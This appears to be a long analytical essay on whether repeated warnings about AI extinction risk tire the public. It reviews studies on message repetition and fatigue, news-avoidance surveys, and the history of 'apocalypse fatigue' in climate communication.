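The classic experiments on repetition are in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979). People heard the same message one, three or five times in a row and then rated how far they agreed with it. Agreement rose and then fell as the number of repetitions increased.

*What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?* describes the second experiment in more detail. In it, 193 students listened to an argument for spending more on their university. Some heard that the plan wouldn't raise tuition fees, and others that it would cost them an extra $70 a quarter. Afterwards they had three minutes to write down what they had been thinking. Objections became rarer with moderate repetition and more common with further repetition, while irrelevant thoughts kept increasing. The number of arguments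 students remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed.

Cacioppo and Petty's explanation is that a few hearings give people time to see the merits of an argument. After that they get bored or feel pressured, and start looking for flaws in it. If so, a bare warning of extinction might lose its effect sooner than a reasoned one, because a second hearing offers little more to appreciate. These results don't show that the public will tolerate only three AI warnings, because hearing a recording five times in one sitting is very different from seeing five news stories over three years.

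People may also stop thinking about a familiar message instead of arguing with it. Claypool and colleagues (2004) contrast the 1979 result with experiments by Garcia-Marques and Mackie, who found that people processed repeated messages less analytically.

Very few researchers have tested the effect of repeating a frightening message. Three old studies in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection did, and in each the fear appeal did worse with more exposures. The effect fell from 0.37 to 0.10 in one, from 0.22 to −0.10 in another, and from −0.99 to −1.23 in the third. This pattern is consistent with fatigue, but each sample had only 27 to 60 people, far too few to distinguish these differences from chance.

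### How researchers measure message fatigue

*No more messages*, a systematic review of 35 studies of message fatigue, found that most of the quantitative studies used a questionnaire that So, Kim and Cohen published in 2017. The questionnaire measures four dimensions of fatigue. *Tailoring dengue health communication* divides them into two that concern the messages (overexposure and redundancy) and two that concern how people feel about them (exhaustion and tedium).

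Researchers adapt the wording of these questions to their subject. *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value* asked people whether messages about COVID-19 were "all beginning to sound the same to me". *The Relationship between Future Anxiety Due to COVID-19 and Vigilance* used the exhaustion questions, including "I am burned out from hearing that COVID-19 is a serious problem" and one about whether health messages made people want to sigh. The average answer was 4.20 on a seven-point scale, which indicates slight fatigue. The same people averaged 5.30 on willingness to keep taking precautions, so fatigue evidently didn't stop most of them from intending to follow the advice.

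A survey measuring fatigue with AI warnings would be easy to write but harder to interpret. Someone who thinks AI is harmless might strongly agree that they are burned out from hearing that it is a serious danger because they disagree with the claim, not because they hear it too often. Someone else might think that all AI warnings sound the same but not be bothered by them.

*Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) combined 18 results from 24,236 people. People who were more tired of the messages tended to have weaker intentions to follow the advice and more beliefs that contradicted it. The correlation was −.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. It doesn't show whether fatigue caused these responses, since people who never liked the advice may tire of it sooner.

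Fatigue can make a message less persuasive by leading people to argue with it (reactance) or ignore it (inattention). Among overweight and obese American adults, inattention helped explain why fatigue was linked to weaker intentions to adopt each of the four habits that an anti-obesity message recommended. Reactance helped explain the link for only one habit. If AI warnings work the same way, angry replies to an article may be a poor guide to how many people it failed to persuade, because inattentive readers don't write replies.

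Message fatigue depends on tone as well as frequency. *Unintended Effects of Health and Risk Communication* reports two experiments on vaccination messages, with 301 and 350 participants. Less controlling language reduced message fatigue more than an extra message designed to prepare people for it. An AI campaigner who keeps telling people what they must do could therefore tire them faster than one who repeats the warning as often but leaves the decision to them.

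### What happens when the messages arrive every day

Experiments can test whether repetition tires people by controlling how often they see a message. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) showed people advertisements about distracted driving every day for nearly two weeks. These people thought more about the message and felt more reactance than people who saw control messages, but they weren't more fatigued and their attitudes didn't differ. Anger was the only reaction that grew steadily with repeated exposure. These results are a serious problem for the simple claim that repetition causes fatigue, although two weeks is much shorter than the years people have been hearing about AI.

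An average can also hide opposite reactions. In *Two faces of message repetition*, So and Song (2023) repeatedly showed 845 people messages about limiting climate change. Repetition made people who were already favourable less fatigued and more persuaded, but made unfavourable people more fatigued and less persuaded. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* therefore recommends repeating a message to those who agree and finding a new strategy for those who don't. So Soares's advice to speak about AI danger "loudly and often" might work well on people who already lean his way and badly on the rest.

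Repeating a claim can also make people believe it more but feel less strongly about it. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent news headlines to people's phones five times a day for 15 days. Some described invented corporate misdeeds, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and participants saw these up to 16 times. On the sixteenth day, 607 people rated these headlines alongside new ones on scales from 0 to 100.

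| Rating | New headlines | Repeated headlines |
|---|---|---|
| How unethical | 80.85 | 79.40 |
| How true | 47.33 | 51.12 |

Participants were also less angry about the repeated misdeeds, which seemed to explain much of the change in their moral judgments. The unethicality rating fell by 0.80 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views, so each doubling lowered it by about half a point, whether from one view to two or from eight to 16. At that rate, 16 views would lower the rating by only about two points out of 100.

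If extinction warnings had the same effect, people who heard many of them would find the danger slightly more believable and slightly less upsetting. A survey that asked only about belief would not detect the weaker emotional response. In Witte's terms, this weaker response might help, since people with less fear to manage have less reason to avoid the subject. The comparison is limited, because a company's misdeeds don't threaten the reader's life. Pillai and colleagues also paid people to reply to each text, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would otherwise have stopped reading.

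Campaigners can try different remedies for these reactions, though the evidence for some is limited. Advertisers have long been interested in varying the message to counter boredom, and Schuman (1990) tested two ways of doing this for a single product. The table lists what to look for in an audience and what to try.

| Mechanism | Sign in the audience | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The threat seems irrelevant | People shrug at the first warning and at later ones | Explain why the danger concerns them |
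| Fear without efficacy | People who believe the warning avoid the subject from the start | Offer a response and evidence that it would work |
| Boredom | Attention falls with each similar warning and recovers when there is something new | Vary the message or give it less often |
| Reactance | People keep listening but get angry and argue | Use less controlling language |
| Dulled feeling | Belief holds steady or rises while anger or fear falls | Uncertain; longer gaps or new information might help |

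## How to read surveys of news avoidance

About four in ten people avoid the news, according to a yearly survey of 48 countries and territories by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. This is useful evidence about news avoidance in general, but poor evidence that extinction warnings make people tune out. The researchers asked about news as a whole, and someone who avoids it may be sick of war, elections or the royal family.

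### The question and the trend

The Reuters Institute asks people, "Do you find yourself actively trying to avoid news these days?" Its headline figure counts those who answer "often" or "sometimes", but not "occasionally". That figure was 29% in 2017, when the institute first asked the question. The institute's *Digital News Report 2025* (2025) puts it at 40%, the same as in 2024 and at that point the joint highest on record. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) gives 42%.

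The Reuters Institute describes avoidance as "essentially flat" over the year, although it rose from 40% to 42%. This is probably because its researchers don't normally treat a change of two points or less as meaningful (*Methodology*, 2026). Rounding may also exaggerate the change, since 40.4% and 41.6% would round to the published figures but are only 1.2 points apart.

The two-point rule makes most sense for a single country, where about 2,000 people answer. More than 97,000 people answered worldwide, and if they were a random sample, chance would almost never produce a two-point change. But they come from online panels, so the institute can't calculate an ordinary margin of error, and a change in who joins the panels could affect the result. A careful journalist would report that avoidance was about the same as a year earlier and well above its 2017 level, rather than announce a new record.

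The comparison with 2017 has problems too. Until 2020, the institute left out people who had used no news in the past month, about 2–3% of those it approached. Even if all of them avoided news, adding 3% would have raised the 2017 figure only to about 31%. The set of countries has also changed, with Serbia joining in 2025. That change can't explain the whole rise, because avoidance also increased between 2017 and 2025 within countries surveyed in both years, from 57% to 61% in Turkey and from 6% to 11% in Japan.

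The timing and geography don't suggest that AI warnings are a major cause of news avoidance. In 2017, six years before the Center for AI Safety's statement, 57% of people in Greece and 57% in Turkey avoided the news. The Reuters Institute's *News Avoidance* (2017) suggests that economic and political turmoil in the two countries may have contributed, though it found no clear pattern across all countries. In 2026 both were among the four countries where at least 60% of people avoided the news, along with Bulgaria and Croatia.

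The institute published its latest figures in June 2026, but people answered the questions between mid-January and the end of February. The figures therefore can't show how anyone reacted to the AI staff letter of July 2026 or to the warning that drew more than 100 million views that September.

### Less interest, and two sudden jumps

The fall in interest in news is much clearer than any change in avoidance over the past year. In the 46 countries and territories with figures for both years, the share of people who were extremely or very interested in news dropped from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026. The fall probably looks steeper because it is measured from 2021, when the pandemic gave people unusual reasons to follow the news. Over the same period, the share of people the institute calls casual users, who typically see news about once a week and have little or no interest in it,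 grew from 16% to 25%.

In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Jim Egan, the report's lead author, offers two kinds of explanation. Phones hold many other things that compete for people's time, and events have left people disillusioned and anxious, which makes some of them less interested in news. Extinction warnings could add to this anxiety, but the institute's list of unsettling developments is long and includes strained alliances, disrupted trade and the effects of climate change. It also includes AI, as something people are getting used to in everyday life, not as a threat to their survival.

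The share of people avoiding news rose nine percentage points in Norway and seven in Denmark between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. The institute suggests that the crisis over Greenland probably contributed, because it escalated in January during the survey. Norwegian media had also covered two scandals involving Crown Princess Mette-Marit very heavily, which "may have proved too much for some audiences".

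These are the researchers' guesses, since the question didn't mention Greenland or the princess. If they are right, a few weeks of heavy coverage can raise avoidance by more than the worldwide average usually moves in a year. That would be some support for the idea that people tire of a story they can't escape. It would also mean that any single year's figure depends on what was in the news that winter. If a famous scientist had warned of extinction in the same weeks, someone could have blamed the warning for the jump, and the survey could not have shown whether it was the cause.

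### Why people say they avoid the news

In 2025 the institute asked people who avoided news at least occasionally to choose their reasons from a list. They could choose as many as they liked, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Reason | Share of people who avoid news at least occasionally | Approximate share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| It has a negative effect on my mood | 39% | 28% |
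| I am worn out by the amount of news | 31% | 22% |
| Too much coverage of conflict or war | 30% | 21% |
| Too much coverage of politics | 29% | 20% |
| There is nothing I can do with the information | 20% | 14% |
| It leads to arguments I'd rather avoid | 18% | 13% |
| It doesn't feel relevant to my life | 18% | 13% |
| It is too hard to understand | 9% | 6% |

The published percentages are those in the middle column, and they are easy to misread. Take the 20% who said there was nothing they could do with the information, which is the answer closest to a lack of efficacy. It would be natural to write that a fifth of the public feels this way. But only 68,542 of the 97,055 people in the survey avoided news at least occasionally, so the share of everyone is:

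0.20 × 68,542 / 97,055 ≈ 0.14

That is about one person in seven. Some of the others may feel just as helpless but follow the news anyway. The survey wouldn't have counted them, because the researchers didn't ask this question of people who never avoid news.

The share of people who avoid the news depends heavily on the definition of avoidance. The 68,542 people are about 71% of the sample, so the institute could have used the same answers to report that seven in ten people avoid the news, rather than four in ten. Neither number is wrong, but a writer who pairs the headline's 40% with the reasons in the table is describing two different groups of people.

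The institute's researchers seem to have made this mistake themselves. They wrote that 48% of "all our respondents" in 2017 cited the news's effect on their mood, but they almost certainly meant 48% of the people who avoided news. If so, a smaller share of avoiders gave this reason in 2025 than in 2017, even though more people were avoiding news. The comparison is rough, because the share who choose any reason depends on which other reasons are listed.

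None of the eight reasons in the institute's chart mentions AI. People could say they had heard too much about war or politics, but someone tired of hearing that AI might kill everyone would have had to choose a general answer, such as mood or the amount of news, which can't be traced to a subject. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) also says that younger people are more likely to feel powerless in the face of "existential issues". The institute's examples are economic insecurity and climate change, whereas in AI safety the phrase usually refers to human extinction.

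People may also avoid the news more because they distrust it than because they are weary of it. Among Americans who avoided news in 2017, 62% of those on the political right said they couldn't rely on it to be true, compared with 18% of those on the left. Left-leaning avoiders were more likely to mention their mood or a feeling that they could do nothing. Running fewer frightening stories might win back some of the left-leaning group, but it wouldn't address the right-leaning group's distrust.

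### Different kinds of avoider

People who miss every warning about AI may do so for unrelated reasons. Gogo's *News Avoidance* summarises a distinction that Skovsgaard and Andersen drew in 2020 between intentional avoiders, who avoid news because they dislike something about it, and unintentional avoiders, who rarely see news because they prefer other things. In a summary for the Constructive Institute, a Danish journalism organisation, Skovsgaard and Andersen give three common reasons for intentional avoidance: people find the news too negative, don't trust it or feel overloaded by the amount of it.

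Avoiders also differ in how much news they avoid. According to the Reuters Institute, consistent avoiders typically have little interest in news and less education, while selective avoiders struggle with overload and protect themselves by avoiding news at certain times or on certain topics. Skovsgaard and Andersen also distinguish occasional avoidance, which comes and goes.

The institute asks whether people are "actively trying" to avoid news, so its question should pick up intentional avoiders and miss unintentional ones. Ruth, the school secretary who turns off the radio when AI doom comes up, avoids news intentionally and selectively. Suppose her neighbour Amir gave up news altogether after an election that upset him, and her nephew Callum watches football and gaming videos and never thinks about news.

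| Person | Kind of avoidance | Likely answer to the survey | AI warnings they have met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Intentional, from one topic | "Occasionally", or "never" if she thinks only of news in general | Many |
| Amir | Intentional, from all news | "Often" | Few since the election |
| Callum | Unintentional | "Never" | Few or none |

Only Amir would count towards the 42%, and AI had nothing to do with his decision. Ruth is the only one with anything like AI doom fatigue, but she wouldn't be counted. Callum sees the least news of the three but would probably say he never avoids it.

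To reach Callum, campaigners would have to put a first warning somewhere he already spends time, such as a gaming channel. News stories may not reach Amir, however well written they are, but a friend or a trade union could still tell him about AI.

A person's type may not be fixed either. In *Selective News Avoidance*, Andersen, Shehata and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people five times to examine whether avoidance is a stable trait or a state that comes and goes. If most avoiders have been that way for years, recent warnings about AI can't be the reason. But if people move in and out of avoidance, AI warnings might be one cause, and journalists could hope to get those readers back.

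### What people say and what they do

People who say they avoid news may still see plenty of it. Palmer, Toff and Nielsen found in 2023 that most selective avoiders consumed almost as much news as people who didn't avoid it. For example, someone who reads three newspapers but skips everything about one war is a selective avoider who still reads more news than most people.

Palmer, Toff and Nielsen also found in their interviews that people's stated motives were a poor guide to how their habits had developed. Those habits came from a mix of deliberate choices and preferences absorbed from society. Someone who grew up in a house where nobody followed the news might sincerely tell a researcher that they avoid it because it is bad for their mood, even though they would hardly have watched it anyway. The researchers therefore object to sorting avoiders by motive. They think avoidance matters most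 when it goes with seeing very little news.

This makes the reasons people gave in 2025 a weaker explanation of their behaviour, but people who say that news wears them out are still telling researchers something about how it feels. In the podcast, Mitali Mukherjee, the Reuters Institute's director, calls avoidance "as much an attitude as it is a behaviour".

Researchers can check people's survey answers against records of the websites they visit. The institute warns that its results won't always match such tracking data, since people forget what they have seen and answer with various biases. But a record of Ruth's web browsing wouldn't include what she hears on the radio, and if it showed that she skipped an article about AI, researchers couldn't tell whether she was tired of the subject or late for work. They would need both her survey answers and her browsing records, from more than one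 point in time, to learn whether repeated warnings have made her tune out.

Little of that evidence exists even for news in general. de Bruin, Espeland and colleagues (2025), in *From intentional avoidance to estrangement?*, treat deliberate avoidance and low news use as separate dimensions and say that researchers still don't know enough about how the two are related over time. Deliberate avoidance might gradually turn into indifference, so that someone who first switched off to protect their mood later stops caring what they miss. AI warnings would then have a lasting loss of audience. Some people might instead take a break and come back, in which case the loss would be temporary.

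People who avoid news can also come across it by accident. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of news in the survey, with 54% of people getting news there. On Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, most users who see news say they generally see it while they are there for something else. Amir could avoid every news bulletin and still come across an AI researcher's resignation video between cooking clips. If he watched it to the end, he would have paid attention to the warning despite avoiding the news.

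These surveys also don't show whether avoiding news makes people feel better. The 39% who mentioned their mood were explaining why they avoided news, not whether it helped. Comparing avoiders with everyone else wouldn't answer the question, because people who already feel low may be more likely to avoid news, and avoiders could then look unhappier even if avoidance helped them. A fair test would ask some people, chosen at random, to cut down on news for a few weeks and then compare their mood with that of the rest. If avoidance does help, people might keep doing it, so Ruth might turn off the radio again the next time AI comes up, however well written the warning is.

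### Are people tired of AI news?

General news avoidance is a poor measure of issue fatigue, which is weariness with one long-running topic, because attention to different topics can move in different directions at the same time. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked roughly 1,000 American adults how closely they paid attention to information on each of 12 topics, many of which were also in its 2024 survey. The table gives the share who answered "extremely" or "very" closely.

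| Topic | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 63% | 60% |
| Elections and politics | 52% | 41% |
| Abortion | 41% | 24% |
| Immigration | 41% | 40% |
| US involvement overseas | 36% | 40% |

With samples this small, sampling error could plausibly explain a change of less than about six points. Attention to elections and abortion fell by well over that. Attention to jobs and to education, which aren't in the table, fell by six points each, so those two changes are borderline. Fatigue might explain the two large falls, but so might timing, since the 2024 interviews took place about three months before a presidential election in which abortion was a major issue. Many people stop following a subject because less is happening, and anyone who finds a similar fall for AI will have to rule that out before calling it fatigue.

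AI was not among the 12 topics. It was also missing from the list of topics in the Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), where 51% of American adults said they regularly followed national politics, 28% the environment, and 21% no topic at all. Both surveys did ask whether people got information from AI chatbots. The Reuters Institute also measured the use of chatbots for news in 2026, and asked how well the media had covered six long-running stories, which included the cost of living and the war in Ukraine but not AI. These researchers have treated AI as a new way of getting news, and have not asked whether people follow it as a subject.

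The survey result that looks most like AI fatigue comes from Talker Research (2026), a polling company that surveyed 2,000 American adults online in March 2026. It found that 54% were "getting tired of hearing" about AI. But the company asked about AI in general, and its other results suggest that many people were tired of the technology being everywhere rather than of warnings about it. In the same survey, 46% said AI was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape, and another 29% felt that social media or work was mostly pushing it on them. People's ideas for getting away from AI included a cabin in Minnesota and destroying a phone. The company also asked the question only once, so the 54% can't show whether people were becoming more tired of AI.

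The figure may not be high for the United States either. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults said in December 2025 that they were worn out by the news. Six in ten said they had cut down on news overall. The questions and samples differed, so the comparison is loose, but Americans could be about as tired of AI as they are of the news in general.

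People can also be tired of a subject and still follow it. In the week of Talker Research's survey, Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) found that 15% of American voters were following news about the government's use of AI very closely and 38% somewhat closely. The total, 53%, is almost exactly the share of adults in Talker's survey who were tired of hearing about AI. A journalist could use one survey to report that most Americans have had enough of AI and the other to report that most are following it, though both could be true of the same person. Neither survey asked about the danger of extinction.

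## What happened with climate warnings

Americans have heard alarming climate forecasts since the late 1980s, and pollsters have asked them about the climate for nearly as long. Climate is therefore a good place to look for the fatigue that surveys of AI news haven't measured. People who think AI warnings backfire often cite climate warnings as a precedent, usually based on one essay and one poll.

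### The essay behind the phrase

Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, who ran a Californian environmental think tank called the Breakthrough Institute, published their essay on "apocalypse fatigue" in November 2009. Citing a Pew Research Center poll, they wrote that the share of Americans who believed the Earth was warming had fallen from 71% in April 2008 to 56% in October 2009, and that the share who thought people were causing it had fallen from 47% to 36%. Pew's own report put belief in warming at 57% rather than 56%, a fall of 14 points in 18 months.

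Nordhaus and Shellenberger thought most people gave climate change a low priority because it seemed distant, was hard to picture and had no clear enemy, since even coal executives were "just in it for a buck". They also drew on the psychologist John Jost's work on system justification, the need to see the existing social order as fair and legitimate. People who feel this need strongly may decide that the scientists are wrong when told that their whole way of life must change, so louder warnings would produce more doubters. They added that some campaigners had hyped the worst scenarios beyond the scientific consensus, so some of the doubt was deserved.

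Very little of this argument is about tiredness, because a person could react defensively to the first warning they heard. The essay also argued that most Americans paid little attention to global warming, which hardly suggests that they had heard too much about it.

Other parts of the essay are hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings drove belief down. Nordhaus and Shellenberger described American opinion as remarkably stable for most of two decades, through periods of heavy coverage and neglect. They also claimed that alarmed campaigners drove away a conservative or moderate for every liberal they recruited. Taken literally, that would leave average opinion unchanged, so it can't explain a fall of 14 points.

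The fall was also in belief, which is only one part of concern. The essay says that roughly two-thirds of Americans had supported government action on greenhouse gases since 1989, and that people would probably keep supporting reasonable measures even if they doubted the science. Citing it as evidence that warnings stop people from acting overstates its claim.

### The recession and the parties

Andrew Kohut, who ran the Pew poll, mostly blamed the economy. People afraid of losing their jobs cared less about the environment, and he thought this probably also made them more sceptical of the science. Nordhaus and Shellenberger replied that the decline had begun earlier, with belief in warming dropping from 79% in July 2006 to 71% in April 2008.

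They were right that the recession can't explain the whole decline. But belief fell by 8 points in the 21 months before April 2008 and by 14 in the 18 months after, about twice as fast, and the recession could easily account for the difference. The recession officially began in December 2007, so the earlier period also included its first few months.

Party politics is another explanation. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions in June 2009, after a bitter argument about its effect on energy prices. Between Pew's two polls, belief in warming fell from 49% to 35% among Republicans, from 75% to 53% among independents and from 83% to 75% among Democrats. The smaller fall among Democrats fits this explanation, but the large fall among independents shows that loyalty to the Republican Party doesn't explain the whole decline.

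In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to separate these causes by tracking American concern from 2002 to 2010. Economic conditions and cues from political leaders mattered most. News coverage also had an effect, but heavier coverage went with more concern, the opposite of what the fatigue theory predicts. Because the researchers used national averages, they could have missed a group of heavy news consumers who were losing interest while everyone else was becoming more worried.

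Pew didn't ask people how many climate warnings they had heard, so nobody can tell from the poll whether belief fell further among those who had heard the most.

### Belief recovered

The low figures of 2009 didn't last. Three long-running series, each of which asks a slightly different question, follow a similar path.

| Pollster and answer | Before | Low point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: there is solid evidence of warming | 71% (April 2008) | 57% (October 2009) | 67% (October 2012) |
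| Yale and George Mason universities: global warming is happening | 71% (November 2008) | 57% (January 2010) | 73% (April 2020) |
| Gallup: I worry about it a great deal | 41% (2007) | 25% (2011) | 45% (2017) |

In 2020 the same universities found that 62% of Americans thought people were causing global warming and 66% were at least somewhat worried (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021, *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*). In late 2024 about seven in ten still said warming was happening. Nordhaus and Shellenberger had written that only about a third of Americans saw warming as a serious threat to themselves. In 2025 Gallup put that share at 48%, the highest it had recorded.

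The fatigue theory might explain the recovery in concern up to 2012 as the result of a rest, since news coverage of climate change fell sharply after the Copenhagen summit of December 2009. It explains the following decade much less well. Coverage became heavy again and school strikers told world leaders that their house was on fire, yet Americans were at least as worried as before.

None of this proves that warnings raised concern, since Americans also went through a series of hot years, wildfires and floods. Some people's views also recovered more than others'. In one 2020 poll that Rode and colleagues cite, 83% of Democrats but only 22% of Republicans thought global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress.

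Doubts about the news coverage followed a similar course in the early years. Gallup found that 31% of Americans in 1997 and 30% in 2006 thought the seriousness of global warming was exaggerated. The share rose to 35% in 2008 and, according to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*, to 48% in 2010. Scepticism was therefore no higher in 2006 than in 1997, despite the warnings in between, but jumped over the next four years.

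### Stoknes's version

The Norwegian psychologist Per Espen Stoknes revived the idea in his 2015 book *What We Think About When We Try Not to Think About Global Warming* and in a 2017 TED talk that used the phrase "apocalypse fatigue". He described five barriers between people and climate messages: distance, doom, dissonance, denial and identity. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they keep driving and flying despite knowing that both do harm, and they can relieve it by doubting the harm.

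Stoknes's account of doom describes something much closer to real fatigue than the 2009 essay does. He argued that frightening people makes them want to avoid the subject, and that people get used to disaster stories after decades of them and go numb. If so, a person's reaction should weaken with each warning. He recommended messages about health and new opportunities, simple actions, visible signs of progress, and encouragement from friends and neighbours.

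The polls are also evidence against his theory. If repeated warnings of doom had been numbing Americans, their worry should have kept falling, but Gallup recorded an unusually high level in the same year as his talk. The theory could still be true of some people, particularly those who follow climate news closely, and a national average wouldn't show it. The other barriers don't depend on repetition. For example, someone who drives to work can feel dissonance after a single documentary.

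### Do dire messages make people doubt the science?

Unlike polls, experiments can separate the effect of a gloomy message from everything else that happens in the same year. Critics of climate alarm most often cite the experiment in *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011). Feinberg and Willer suspected that a terrible forecast threatens people's belief in a just world, where good people don't suffer for no reason. Someone who holds that belief strongly might protect it by deciding that the forecast is wrong.

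In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about warming and how just they thought the world was. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire*, half then read a news article about global warming that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions. Among students who strongly believed in a just world, the hopeful ending reduced scepticism and the apocalyptic one increased it. Students whose belief was weak didn't show this pattern.

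The second experiment had only 45 participants, recruited online. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, they first unscrambled sentences in what looked like a puzzle. Some were given sentences that described the world as fair, and others were given sentences that described it as unfair. Everyone then watched frightening videos about warming. Those given the fair-world sentences came out more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

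The samples are very small for such a complicated effect. If the 97 students had divided evenly by article and strength of belief, each of the four groups would have had about 24 people. The finding depends on comparing those groups, so a few unusual students could have produced it.

Willer and Feinberg, who ran the original experiments, came to doubt the evidence themselves. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called those experiments underpowered (too small to detect the effect reliably) and proposed several replications with 6,860 people in total.

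Many of the same researchers then worked on a broader test, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). It found only limited evidence for three highly cited strategies in five replication studies with 3,216 people. This is a reason to expect weak effects from famous climate messages in general, but it doesn't establish the effect of dire messages in particular. The 2011 result is an interesting possibility, but a poor basis for advising anyone to stop warning people until a large replication reports the same pattern.

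The experiments also compared two kinds of ending, and the hopeful article was still about global warming. ThinkProgress' *Why science-based dire warnings are an essential part of good climate messaging* made this point at the time, arguing that campaigners should explain the catastrophe and the affordable solutions together. Witte's model of fear appeals would predict much the same. Later evidence on solutions is mixed. *Problem-oriented or solution-oriented?* (2026) found that stories about solutions increased people's intentions to help the environment more than stories about problems did. But *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis* (2025) rewrote a scientific climate report to emphasize what people could do, and found little sign that the new wording changed their intentions.

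### Gloom in 63 countries

The largest experiment on gloomy climate messages compared 11 ways of persuading people. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested approaches suggested by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person randomly received either one of the 11 approaches or, as a control, a passage of literature to read. One approach, which the researchers called "doom and gloom" messaging, aimed to produce negative emotions by describing the consequences of climate change.

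Everyone then rated statements about whether climate change was a serious threat and said how strongly they supported nine policies, such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share on social media a fact about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions.

The last measure was a deliberately boring task, meant to show how much tedium people would accept to help the environment. They saw pages of two-digit numbers and ticked each number with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 27 but not 72. Each completed page paid for a charity to plant one tree. People could do up to eight pages and stop whenever they liked. In total, their work paid for 333,333 trees.

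The gloomy message had different effects on different outcomes.

| Outcome | Average effect of gloom | People with low or moderate belief in climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | No increase | Support fell |
| Willingness to share a climate fact | 12.1% higher | Also higher |
| Trees planted | Fewer | Also fewer |

The dire messages increased sharing more than any other approach. People were offered a fact about food to share, so the messages didn't simply make them want to spread more gloom. Average belief in climate change didn't fall. That counts against the claim that dire messages generally make people doubt the science, although the tournament didn't separate people by their belief in a just world, as Feinberg and Willer had.

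Sceptics differed from other people mainly in how the gloomy message affected their support for policy. Among people whose initial belief was between zero and about 65 on a 100-point scale, the message seemed to reduce support for climate policies, even though it made sceptics more willing to share. A campaigner who measured success by shares could therefore miss a loss of support among sceptics. This result is less certain than the averages because Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated initial beliefs with a statistical model instead of asking people before showing them a message.

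People who had just read about catastrophe may have planted fewer trees because they were tired of the survey. The drop looks like the best evidence for the fatigue theory, and Vlasceanu and colleagues considered whether gloom had made planting a few trees seem futile. But the messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through. Someone who has set aside 20 minutes for a survey will have less time left for ticking numbers after a long message, whatever its subject. Writing a letter to a child of the future also reduced planting, even though that task isn't a message of doom.

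After the researchers adjusted for the time each message took, five of the 11 approaches increased planting, but gloom was not one of them. One of the five was based on system justification, the theory Nordhaus and Shellenberger had used to explain why warnings failed. The task also made a loss easier to detect than a gain, because about half of all participants completed all eight pages, the maximum.

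Members of the team drew a stronger conclusion in an article on Resilience, writing that their research suggested "very serious downsides to doomerism". The reduced support among doubters is a fair reason for concern. The tree result is a weaker reason, because the message's length may have put people off more than its content did.

A second tournament, described in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), looked at public, political and financial support for collective climate action in the United States. It tested 17 messages on 31,324 people, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). That headline credits positive messages, but a related preprint on the emotions that 17 climate messages produce is titled *Climate Communications Evoking both Negative and Positive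 Emotions Drive Advocacy*. The preprint doesn't support cutting out all the bad news, as a campaigner who read only the headline might do.

### Is hope any better?

Critics of doom messaging often recommend hope instead. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement meant taking action, intending to act, supporting policies or looking for information. "Hopium" is a joke name for hope that, like opium, makes people too comfortable to act.

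On average, more hopeful people were slightly more engaged (r = 0.18). But engagement was higher among people who were hopeful that they could do something (r = 0.40) and lower among those who were hopeful that climate change wasn't really a problem (r = −0.40). These correlations don't show that hope makes people act, because people who are already active may become hopeful as a result of what they do.

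The 24 experiments are more useful for that. In them, hopeful messages barely increased engagement. The average effect was d = 0.08, which means that a typical person who received a hopeful message was more engaged than about 53% of the comparison group. Messages that society could solve the problem had an effect of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Messages about what people could do themselves had a larger effect, 0.18, but only two studies tested them.

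When a study included both a frightening message and a neutral one, Geiger and colleagues compared the hopeful message with the neutral one. Their result therefore shows that hope adds little to plain information about the climate, and does not establish that hope works better than fear. It also does not support the worry that hopeful messages generally make people complacent.

### Fear and dread

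*Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, 2026) reports a study in which 418 people in the UK rated ten emotions they were feeling, each from 0 to 100. People who felt more fearful supported climate policies more strongly (β = 0.20, p = .03), and people who felt more dread supported them less (β = −0.24, p = .01). Neither emotion predicted belief in climate change or the number of trees people planted.

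Each β measures how support changes with one emotion when the other nine stay the same. The differences were small in practice. Someone who rated their fear ten points higher than an otherwise similar person scored about 11 points higher on policy support, out of a possible 900, while someone who rated their dread ten points higher scored about 14 points lower. Together, the ten emotions and participants' gender explained about 5% of the differences in support.

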